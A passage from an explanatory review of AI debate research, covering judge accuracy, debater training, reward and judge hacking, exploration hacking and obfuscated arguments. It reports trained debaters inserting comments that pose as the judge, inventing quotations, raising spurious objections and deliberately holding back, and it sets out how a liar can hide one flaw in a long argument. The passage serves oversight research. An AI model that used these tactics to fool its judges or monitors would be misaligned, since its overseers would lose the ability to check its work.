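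A curve that rises throughout the tested range can also fall at higher ratings. Suppose that two judges each hear a model with rating s debate a copy of itself. With the first judge, the honest copy leads the dishonest one by 100 + 0.6s points. With the second, the lead is 60(s/300)⁴ points smaller, because this judge has a weakness that only very skilled liars can exploit. The following table shows the percentages of correct verdicts that the Elo formula gives for these leads.

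| Model's rating | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 64.0 | 67.9 | 71.5 | 74.9 | 83.4 | 89.4 |
| Second judge | 64.0 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 74.5 | 78.0 | 59.4 |

If the experimenters' best model has a rating of 150, the two judges' accuracy differs by only 0.4 percentage points at that rating. Even an experimenter who knew both formulas would need almost 90,000 judgments to tell which judge was being tested (with the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power). But if optimal play corresponds to a rating of 450, one judge is right 89% of the time there and the other 59%. Nobody knows the rating of an optimal debater, so it is unclear how far to extend the curve.

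The ratings on the horizontal axis describe a debater's success with a particular judge. Khan and colleagues showed people debates by GPT-4-Turbo, which model judges had rated at 141, and by two weaker debaters rated at 79 and −60. The human judges were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters and more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo. But the model judges' ratings put the two weaker debaters 139 points apart, more than twice the 62 points between the better of them and GPT-4-Turbo. People and models evidently find different things persuasive, so a curve plotted with a model's ratings may have a different shape for people.

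Ratings can also reflect a judge's biases. GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments, and debaters who wrote more earned higher ratings, so Khan and colleagues imposed strict word limits. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their Gemini judges underrated GPT-3.5 because models prefer text from their own family. When debaters exploit a bias, their ratings rise, but accuracy stays the same if both sides exploit it equally and falls if liars can exploit it better.

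A single Elo rating can also hide how vulnerable a debater is. Suppose A beats B in 70% of debates, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. The best-fitting Elo ratings are equal and predict 50% for every pair. But anyone who knows that A is the opponent can choose C and win 70% of the time.

Self-play is also limited because the honest and dishonest debaters always come from the same model and have the same number of arguments to choose from. Experimenters learn more by varying the two sides separately. For instance, they can keep the honest debater at the best of 16 arguments while the liar chooses from 1, 4, 16 and then 64. If accuracy keeps falling, the accuracy this honest debater can guarantee is lower than self-play suggested. Varying the honest side against a fixed liar shows how much the honest side could still gain. Best-of-N soon reaches its limits as a way to strengthen either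 side, and training the debaters, the subject of the next section, allows a more thorough search.

### Models that argue worse for what they don't believe

Companies train most language models to be honest, which may make them poor liars. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded. If these debaters always concede, the judge is right every time, but the experiment doesn't test the judge's skill. If they concede in 20% of debates and the judge is right in 80% of the rest, the measured accuracy is 84%.

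Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing wrong answers that the story makes plausible and by telling the debaters not to concede. Still, a small change to the wording of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of the questions. They recommend tuning debaters for a high Elo rating rather than for the judge's accuracy. A prompt that makes debaters with the wrong answer concede raises the judge's accuracy, but it lowers the debaters' rating because they lose those debates.

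Even when models don't concede, they may argue less persuasively against their own beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They put each of 300 questions to four models five times, took each model's most frequent answer as its belief, and dropped every question on which rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145. Each pair of models debated both sides of every question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged each debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed.

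The cause is less clear. The questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't measure the judge's accuracy. Across the 24 verdicts on a question, the judge chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was defending it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own beliefs played a large part. If the judge tends to share the debaters' beliefs, a debater arguing for its own belief will often be defending what the judge already believes. The models also may not have argued worse against their beliefs. When GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model without knowing what the model believed, it rated the ones against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

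Swapping sides between two debaters shows which of them is better, but it doesn't remove this handicap if both know the right answer, because whichever model is assigned the wrong answer has to argue against its belief. To measure the handicap, experimenters need questions on which two models disagree. Suppose that A believes the correct answer, B believes the wrong one, and they are otherwise equally skilled. Suppose also that defending the correct answer gives a debater a 200-point Elo advantage, and that arguing against its belief lowers its rating by 100 points. The judge's accuracy in the four possible pairings, including debates between copies of the same model, would then be as follows.

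| | A defends the wrong answer | B defends the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A defends the correct answer | 85% | 76% |
| B defends the correct answer | 76% | 64% |

The debates in the top row differ only in whether the liar believes the lie, and this changes accuracy by 9 points. When both debaters have read the hidden story and know the answer, every debate is like the one in the top left, so the measured accuracy would be 85%. A liar who argued as well as a believer would lower this to 76%. Real models also differ in skill, so the experimenters should have A be right on half the questions and B on the other half, and average the results. They should also swap the order of the arguments, as Carro and colleagues did.

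Using a model without the handicap would be more direct. Khan and colleagues expect that models trained only to be helpful, without the usual training in honesty, would be better at defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their study with such models.

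## Training debaters until neither can do better against the judge

Unlike choosing the best of several arguments, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making winning arguments more likely. Over many small steps, the model can learn to make arguments that it would almost never have written before. Developers using debate would also train their debaters this way, so results with trained debaters are usually better evidence of judge quality than results with untrained ones. The difference depends on how close the training has come to an equilibrium.

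### The training loop

Experimenters usually give one model a question and have it debate a copy of itself, with different instructions for each side. They pick one turn in the debate, have the model write several versions of it, and continue the debate from each version to the end. A judge that stays the same throughout training scores every finished debate, for example by stating how likely each answer is to be correct. A training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write the versions that scored well and less likely to write the others. The updated model then debates a copy of itself, so each side faces a stronger opponent than before.

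The experimenters stop when the debaters no longer seem to improve. Improvement is harder to see than in other kinds of training because the two sides' rewards always add up to the same total. If the judge gives one debater 0.7, it gives the other 0.3, so the model's average over both roles stays at 0.5 throughout training. To see progress, experimenters have to track each role separately or match the current model against older versions of itself.

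### A model in place of the judge

People are too slow to score all the debates that training requires. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) ran two fairly small rounds of training. Each round trained both sides on 1,252 questions and branched every debate into four endings, which makes about 10,000 verdicts. At 15 to 20 minutes per debate, the length Irving and Askell had in mind, people would have needed 2,500 to 3,300 hours for a single round. Harder tasks make the problem worse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post accompanying a paper of the same title, that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They propose that people design the rules of the debate and audit the results, while a language model gives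 the individual verdicts.

A model that stands in for human judges adds its own errors to theirs, as the simulated judges in the safety case do. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls these added errors generalisation error. Suppose people judge 85% of a set of two-option debates correctly, and the model agrees with them on 90% of the set. The model's accuracy could then be anywhere from 75%, if it disagrees only where people are right, to 95%, if it disagrees only where they are wrong.

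Training also changes how often the disagreements come up. Suppose one kind of false argument always fools the model but rarely fools people, and it occurs in one ordinary debate in 200. It lowers the measured agreement by half a percentage point at most, so nobody notices. A liar trained against the model may learn to use it in every debate. Experimenters therefore need people to judge samples of the newest debates as training goes on. Correcting the model of the judge changes the game the debaters are playing, so they then need more training.

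A language model that has learned nothing from human verdicts can be a poor stand-in for a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debates made people more accurate. They also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Anyone using Gemma to predict the debates' effect on people would have wrongly expected them to become less accurate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer is correct, which undermines training a model against its own verdicts.

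### Small gains on hidden stories

Arnesen and colleagues used hidden QuALITY stories again. They first trained their debater, the small open model Llama 3 8B, to imitate transcripts from the earlier experiments by Michael and Khan. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. It initially sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, so they trained it on the human verdicts from the same experiments, which made it more accurate and its stated confidence more reliable.

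At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed from it. The training method was a variant of direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the better of two responses. The standard method uses only the information that one response is better. The variant also uses the size of the difference. For speeches with rewards r₁ and r₂, it trains the model to prefer the first with probability

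1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

With rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, this is 67%. With rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, it is 94%, so a large improvement has more influence than a small one.

The model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% before self-play to 67% afterwards, and the final version beat the starting one 82.5% of the time. The judge's accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points (a highly statistically significant increase), so most of what the debaters learned must have helped dishonest debaters nearly as much as honest ones. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but they did not make the judge any more accurate.

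The debaters seem to have learned mainly to quote more. The final version quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the starting one. Judges were just as accurate in one-turn debates, where neither debater could reply, so replies made little difference. Averaged over all versions of the model, accuracy was 77% with debate and 75% when the judge read arguments from two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing what the other wrote.

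Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the debaters had learned tricks that worked only on their judge. They had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the same models. Win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants, but not the debaters, had exploited quirks of the judge, although two models from the same company may share some weaknesses. The accuracy was measured with an 8B model after two rounds of training, and Arnesen and colleagues saw signs that more training would raise it further, so the debaters had probably not reached an equilibrium.

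### Mathematics, with and without a critic

Two years after their study of untrained debaters, Kenton's team trained much stronger ones in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They used competition mathematics and hid nothing from the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts supply the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward without doing the task well, and it is called judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge.

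The debater was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The debater played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge independently decided eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. If it accepted the answer six times, Alice received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Alice chose her own answer, so nobody had to lie about the solution. But Bob gained only when the judge rejected the answer, so he was the honest debater when Alice was wrong and the dishonest one when she was right.

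For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob, on the judge's verdicts alone, and with an answer key instead of the judge.

| Source of Alice's reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)). The 2-point gain comes from four training runs with debate and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate was better, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also needed the answer key to find each peak, and a developer who needs debate won't have one.

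The researchers think it matters more that Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak when Bob was present. Without him, it soon declined while her reward kept rising. She had learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%.

These accuracies are Alice's. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right. Like macro-F1, it guards against overrating a judge who accepts everything. The coefficient fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

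This stability depended on limiting Bob's criticism to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, Bob wrote at length, which swayed the judge, and he won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed. These failed experiments are at least as informative about the judge's quality as the successful ones, because they exposed a weakness that untrained critics hadn't. A judge who rejects nearly everything after hearing from a trained critic is a bad judge for that format. The same judge does better in the format with a word limit, but the limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

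Even with the limit, Bob didn't stay honest through training. He had one set of instructions to confirm correct solutions and another to look for the strongest evidence against every solution, but he ended up behaving the same way under both, rarely conceding and often quibbling about the wording of the problem. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob went further and invented quotations. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the damage, though it hadn't helped with the stronger judge.

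When debaters trained on a fifth of the problems, their skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than their skill at mathematics did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same whatever the question, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a dishonest debater who finds one systematic error can use it on almost any question.

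According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues had a more troubling result that year with a similar design. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge hacking got worse during training. Their debater, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems in MATH, the standard set they used. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The two experiments used different models, problems and training methods, so we can't tell from comparing them what made the hacking worse.

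An invented example shows how the solver can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 82% to 42%. But the judge is still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions. A solver's rising accuracy is therefore no evidence that the judge is reliable.

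Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't learn gave no improvement over the judge alone. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by choosing the best of several responses and found that optimising the critic added little. If training the critic makes little difference on a task, the judge may be hard to fool, or the search may have missed ways to fool it.

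### What a flat reward curve can hide

Bob's reward levelled off early in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. This could have happened because Alice and Bob were improving at the same pace, so the researchers matched saved versions of Alice with versions of Bob from 5% of the run earlier and later. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. Neither made consistent progress after those points.

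The debaters may also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a liar learns to invent quotations, and the honest debater learns to check them. The liar then switches to false statistics. The honest debater, limited to 100 words, checks statistics instead of quotations, so the liar goes back to inventing quotations. Accuracy might stay near 80% throughout, although at any moment a liar who knew what the honest debater was checking could do much better. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles, but matches between versions 5% apart could miss a slow one. Playing the final version against opponents from all stages of training is a better check. If there is a cycle, an honest debater that picks one of its saved versions at random before each debate may be harder to exploit than the latest version alone, just as choosing at random is the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors.

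Training can also get stuck at a local optimum, where only a very different strategy would be better. Starting from different points partly checks for this. Bob ended up behaving the same way after two different sets of instructions, which is reassuring. But when Kenton and colleagues told him to mislead the weakened judge, he was still inventing arithmetic errors late in training, and the judge did worse than when he had started with ordinary instructions. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with a version of the prover-estimator protocol. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but the debaters still settled into degenerate strategies, so a proof that a game has a good equilibrium doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

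Buhl and colleagues considered the main danger to be exploration hacking, in which a debater deliberately holds back. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied models made to underperform on certain topics, and found that they recovered more slowly with a weaker judge in one experiment and with longer debates in another. UK AISI suggests having a trusted model write many responses and measuring how much better the best one is than a typical one. If a debater gains much less than this from training, it may be holding back.

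### Training a fresh opponent against a frozen debater

A stronger test is the search for best responses described earlier, in which experimenters freeze one debater and train a new opponent only to beat it. The new opponent shouldn't start from the final version of the old opponent, which may share blind spots with the frozen debater because the two trained together. Suppose the experimenters do this for both sides and get the following results on fresh questions.

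| Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| From joint training | From joint training | 84% |
| Frozen | New | 71% |
| New | Frozen | 88% |

The 84% describes only one pair of debaters, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on judge quality. We can conclude from the 71% only that the frozen honest debater can't guarantee more than 71%, and from the 88% only that the frozen liar can't hold every honest debater below 88%. As with the bracket described earlier, judge quality is sure to lie between 71% and 88% only if both searches found the best possible opponents.

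The new debaters changed the result by 13 points and 4 points. Apart from sampling error, the exploitabilities of the two frozen debaters (how far each falls short of the equilibrium result) must therefore add up to at least 17 points. Joint training hadn't reached an approximate equilibrium, even though the curves looked flat.

Sampling error matters most for the smaller change, the 4-point gain. With 1,000 independent debates in each condition, the gain's 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way.

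Accuracy may have fallen to 71% because the new liar found a flaw in the judge that no honest debater can overcome, or only because it found a trick that this honest debater had never met. The next step is to train another honest debater against the new liar. If accuracy recovers to 81%, most of the fall came from the first honest debater's lack of preparation. If it stays near 71% after long training from several starting points, the judge is the more likely cause.

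The experimenters can then repeat the procedure. Suppose they train an honest debater against both liars, and the most damaging new liar they can find brings the judge's accuracy down to 77%. This raises the estimated lower bound from 71% to 77%. If no honest debater gets the judge above 81% against the liar found in the previous round, the estimated upper bound falls from 88% to 81%. The range is now 4 points wide instead of 17, but it still depends on the quality of the searches.

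Experimenters can test whether training finds a debater's weaknesses by planting one. They might train an honest debater never to question dates, then see whether a dishonest debater trained against it learns to get dates wrong. If it doesn't, the same training's failure to produce a liar that beats the real honest debater is weak evidence that no such liar exists. UK AISI similarly proposes deliberately building models that exploration hack, to test ways of preventing it.

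The search for a better honest debater may be the harder of the two. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with an answer key while Alice's model stayed fixed. He learned fairly well when they rewarded him for saying whether her solutions were right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade. If honest debaters generally learn this slowly, a search that stops at 88% may be well short of the best honest reply.

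### Superhuman Go programs that lose

Researchers have applied the frozen-opponent test to the board game Go. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

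It won by getting KataGo to let a large ring of stones be surrounded and captured, not by playing Go well. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late. The method also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Millions of games of self-play had not corrected the weakness, presumably because KataGo rarely faced an opponent that played that way.

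A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences against the attack: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same trap.

Go is an easier case than debate because its rules decide the winner without error. KataGo's defeats were therefore due entirely to its own play, but an honest debater that loses to a specially trained liar may have lost because the judge made a mistake.

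## Arguments whose flaw no debater can find

A liar can also win when the judge makes no mistake and the honest debater plays as well as its computing power allows. This happens when the liar's argument contains an error that the honest debater cannot practically find.

In unbounded optimal play, the definition of judge quality, Q, takes the best result over all possible strategies, including some that no computer could carry out in the age of the universe. In bounded optimal play, each debater uses the best strategy it can carry out with a fixed amount of computation. The formula for Q stays the same, but h and d range only over strategies within that budget. A tighter budget can lower Q, because the honest debater misses errors, or raise it, because the liar misses the most misleading arguments.

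Q can differ widely between bounded and unbounded play, even for the same judge. Suppose an experimenter collects 600-digit numbers, half of them prime and half the product of two large secret primes, and asks whether each one is prime. A computer can answer quickly with a standard test, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. The judge can multiply but doesn't understand the test. If the debaters have unlimited computation, the one arguing that a number isn't prime can name its factors whenever that's true, so the judge is always right and Q is 100%. If their computation is limited, neither debater can name the factors, so the judge has to guess and Q is 50%. Real debaters always have limited computation, so experiments can only estimate the bounded version.

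### One false step in a hundred

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described the "obfuscated arguments problem". A dishonest debater presents a long argument with very few false steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false. The problem had come up in the team's debates about physics puzzles, and Barnes and Christiano thought a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every puzzle they had studied.

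Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and the honest debater has time to check five. If the debater has no clue where to look, it has a 5% chance of finding the false step. It would have to check 90 steps to raise that chance to 90%.

The judge also hears correct arguments of the same length. In those debates the liar is the critic, who claims that there must be an error somewhere, checks five steps and finds nothing. Suppose there are 200 long arguments, half of them correct, and the critics find the error in five of the 100 flawed ones. The other 195 look alike to the judge, who sees five sound steps, one debater who says that an error is unlikely, and another who says that there must be one. The best rule is to accept all 195, which makes the judge right about 105 of the 200 arguments, or 52.5%, compared with 100 if the judge rejects them all. Even a perfectly rational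 judge will therefore be wrong almost half the time. A judge who reports 51% confidence in an argument that survives the checks has made no mistake, because 100 of the 195 surviving arguments are correct.

A liar can build these arguments without knowing where the flaw is. In a recipe from Barnes and Christiano, a liar defending a false claim F picks another statement, A, that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, only the second claim is false, and if A is false, only the first is. The liar doesn't know which. Splitting each claim again in a similar way gives four claims, and seven rounds of splitting give 128, still with only one false.

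The honest debater could get around this problem by convincing the judge that a critic would have found any error that existed. It might do this in the primes example by explaining that factoring a number is much harder than checking the proof behind the test. Barnes and Christiano therefore treat factoring as an illustration and don't expect it to cause trouble in practice. They saw no similar explanation available for the physics arguments. An expert may distrust a line of reasoning because it resembles approaches that have failed before, but a debater can't easily turn that experience into steps that a layperson can check.

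Some long arguments are safe because their conclusions could be wrong only if many steps were false. If 20 of the 100 steps had to be false, five random checks would find at least one 68% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can otherwise be trusted only with arguments small enough for the debaters to search. For debaters limited to polynomial time, this shrinks the questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class of questions where a "yes" has a short proof that a fast randomized program can check with high probability.

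### Writing out every step

One remedy is to have the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check, as in the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. The paper's motivating example is a language model that drafts a long contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. The judge would need to look at only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

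In the example with 100 steps, the protocol requires an honest debater who can check all 100. With such a debater, it always finds the false step, but it doesn't help a debater who can check only five.

The debaters must also be able to write the argument down, which is a harder requirement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. If the system reasons in 1,000 steps and the version for people grows as the cube of that number, that version has a billion steps. A programmer in the same position would have to document every line of code so fully that the documentation answered any plausible criticism.

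Barnes and Christiano think that human experts, too, are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. Debates that explore only part of the argument avoid the need to write it all out, but they bring back the problem of hidden flaws.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

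Prover-estimator debate, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, still explores only one path through the argument, but it changes the critic's task. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice, the prover, then has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
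2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on how the earlier subclaims turn out. A random draw makes each one true or false with the probability he stated, and the results determine whether the current claim comes out true (1) or false (0).
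4. If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier probability for the claim. If she said "too high", she receives the same amount with the opposite sign, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. Once a claim is simple enough, the judge's decision replaces the random draw.

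The rewards in step 4 grow each round, so Alice gains only if she can predict the direction in which Bob will contradict himself or the judge.

Suppose Alice presents the flawed argument in ten groups of ten steps. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He says that exactly one group contains an error and that each group is equally likely to contain it, so the first group has a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks that group and says that 90% is too low. Bob then gives its first step a 99% chance of being true, which is consistent with his 90% for the group. Alice says that this is also too low, and the judge checks the step. In 99 cases out of 100 the step is true and she gains 0.01, and in the remaining case it is false and she loses 0.99, so on average she gains nothing even though Bob never found the flaw.

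Bob's estimates have to account for whatever Alice knows. If she knew which step was false, she could avoid it and gain 0.01 every time. The theorem shows that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that leaves her almost no such advantage, though it takes more computation than hers. The bound on this extra computation grows very fast with the number of subclaims per round. Going from five subclaims to ten, with everything else equal, multiplies the bound by about 2,000.

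The proof also doesn't provide a way to train such a Bob. Its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it in practice. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, the construction probably has to take exponential time, though nobody has proved this. Another question on the list is whether a better protocol could bring back counterarguments, which Bob no longer makes.

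### Correct arguments that the protocol can't reward

When Alice is right, she wins by always picking the subclaim where Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth. If he keeps lying, the judge eventually contradicts him, and if he switches to honest estimates, he contradicts himself. Her later rewards outweigh any earlier losses. This strategy works only if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and the argument is stable.

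An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. If an argument is stable with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, errors of up to 10 points in the subclaims can move the conclusion by at most 5 points. Suppose a conclusion needs ten true subclaims, and Bob rates each of them at 90%. The conclusion's probability falls from 100% to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the argument is unstable. If the conclusion instead rests on a majority vote among eleven independent pieces of evidence, and Bob rates each at 90%, its probability falls only to 99.97%.

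When an argument is unstable, Bob can make its true conclusion look doubtful by lowering every estimate slightly. None of his errors is large enough for Alice to gain much by exposing it, so she may lose even though she is right. The guarantee against false answers doesn't depend on stability, so the developer misses out on a useful answer, but a liar is no more able to get a false one accepted.

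Real arguments may often be unstable. UK AISI expects most of them to contain at least one step that everything else depends on, such as the interpretation of the question. Later evidence cannot make up for a mistake in that step. The proofs assume that everyone, including Bob, already knows these critical steps, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

Adding evidence to make an argument stable is risky because the evidence may not be independent. Eleven studies that used the same faulty instrument should count as one piece of evidence, but the vote would count them as eleven. The protocol can't detect this, so the judge has to check for independence by other means. If the evidence isn't independent, the guarantee against false answers may fail too.

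### How little the judge needs to read

Giving the judge more time wouldn't have helped with the 100-step argument. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of a debate a judge has to read. Their measure, Debate Query Complexity, is the smallest number of bits the judge must read from the question and transcript combined for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The transcript can be as long as the debaters like.

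Alice writes out an entire computation as a network of logic gates, each with two inputs and one output, so that the judge has to read only a few bits. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge then reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a network of s gates. That is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. If Bob knew which gate to name, the judge could settle a dispute about a network of 100 gates by reading ten bits.

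The paper proves that for any question debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs only a number of lookups proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. It gives a figure of around 20 for a question of a million bits. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge needs at least log₂ n lookups, which is also about 20 for a million bits. Choosing lookups at random lowers this minimum by at most three, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

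These results assume debaters with unlimited computation and a judge who never misreads a bit. The paper leaves open whether such small numbers are possible when the debaters' computation is limited, and whether debates between language models come close to them. A lookup also takes much less effort than a human judgement, since a person may need several minutes to understand one step of a real argument. Still, if judges in an experiment run out of time, the theory suggests changing the format to make the debaters narrow the dispute further before experimenters conclude that the question is too hard for people to judge.

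### Looking for hidden flaws in model debates

Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debaters to test whether the protocol resists obfuscation in practice, but the training failed. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as debaters on questions about long QuALITY passages, with larger models as judges. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover only after every fifth, because the theory requires the estimator to adapt to the prover's strategy.

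Neither learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate, the 3-billion-parameter model's estimates were close to 50% at every level, although it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and argue that larger models alone wouldn't fix it. But they also list the small models and short debates as limitations, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

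It is even weaker evidence about obfuscation, because Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation or plant any hidden flaws. A prover that can't produce coherent subclaims can't hide a subtle error in them. Guan and Hou recommend that later tests use long arguments with hidden flaws, in which some steps are much harder to check than others.

The numbers with secret factors would suit such a test. The liar claims that a number has no factors in any of a hundred ranges. The experimenter chose the factors, so knows which ranges contain them, and can make the flaw harder to find by using larger primes. The test also needs equally long arguments about real primes, because otherwise a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting every argument. Results from people may be a poor guide to how common the tactic will be among models because, as Barnes and Christiano's team acknowledged, models might be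 able to use it even if people aren't naturally good at it.

### Deciding what caused a defeat

After a liar wins with a long argument, the experimenter can find the false step and clearly explain the flaw to the judge. If the judge agrees that the step is false, other debaters with the same computing budget as the honest one can try to find it without help.

| Result of the follow-up | Cause of the defeat |
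|---|---|
| The judge still believes the false step | The judge |
| The judge rejects the step, and another debater finds it within the budget | The honest debater |
| The judge rejects the step, but no debater finds it within the budget | The debate format, at that budget |

So the second search is useful only when the judge rejects the step. If the judge still believes it, a debater who had found it would have lost anyway. The last row indicates obfuscation, though a strategy within the debaters' compute limit might have worked even if the search found none. Experimenters should attribute these defeats to the debate format, because a different one, such as prover-estimator debate, might have prevented them with the same judge and the same computation.

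Suppose the judge is wrong in 40 of 200 debates, an observed accuracy of 80%, and the follow-up attributes 16 of these defeats to the judge, 14 to the honest debater and 10 to obfuscation. If the honest debater had found every flaw within its reach, accuracy would have been 87%, and with unlimited computation it would have been 92%. Both of these hypothetical figures apply only to the liars in the experiment, who might have obfuscated more often with practice. To measure how well the judge recognises errors, an experimenter can set the ten obfuscated debates aside. They have to stay in the estimate of bounded Q, because a developer who trained with this format would be rewarding those ten lies.

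A liar can also use obfuscation to make the judge reject a correct argument, by claiming that it contains an error nobody can find. The experimenter should record these losses by the honest debater separately, since the argument has no false step to show the judge.

Asking judges for probabilities makes it easier to tell whether they handled an obfuscated debate well. Michael and colleagues argue that debate can remain useful even where it can't verify an answer, as long as judges avoid being confidently wrong in ways that a debater can exploit. In the example with 200 arguments, a judge can reasonably give an unrefuted argument a 51% chance of being correct, but giving it 95% is a mistake that a dishonest debater can learn to cause again.

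## Testing the judge directly for systematic errors

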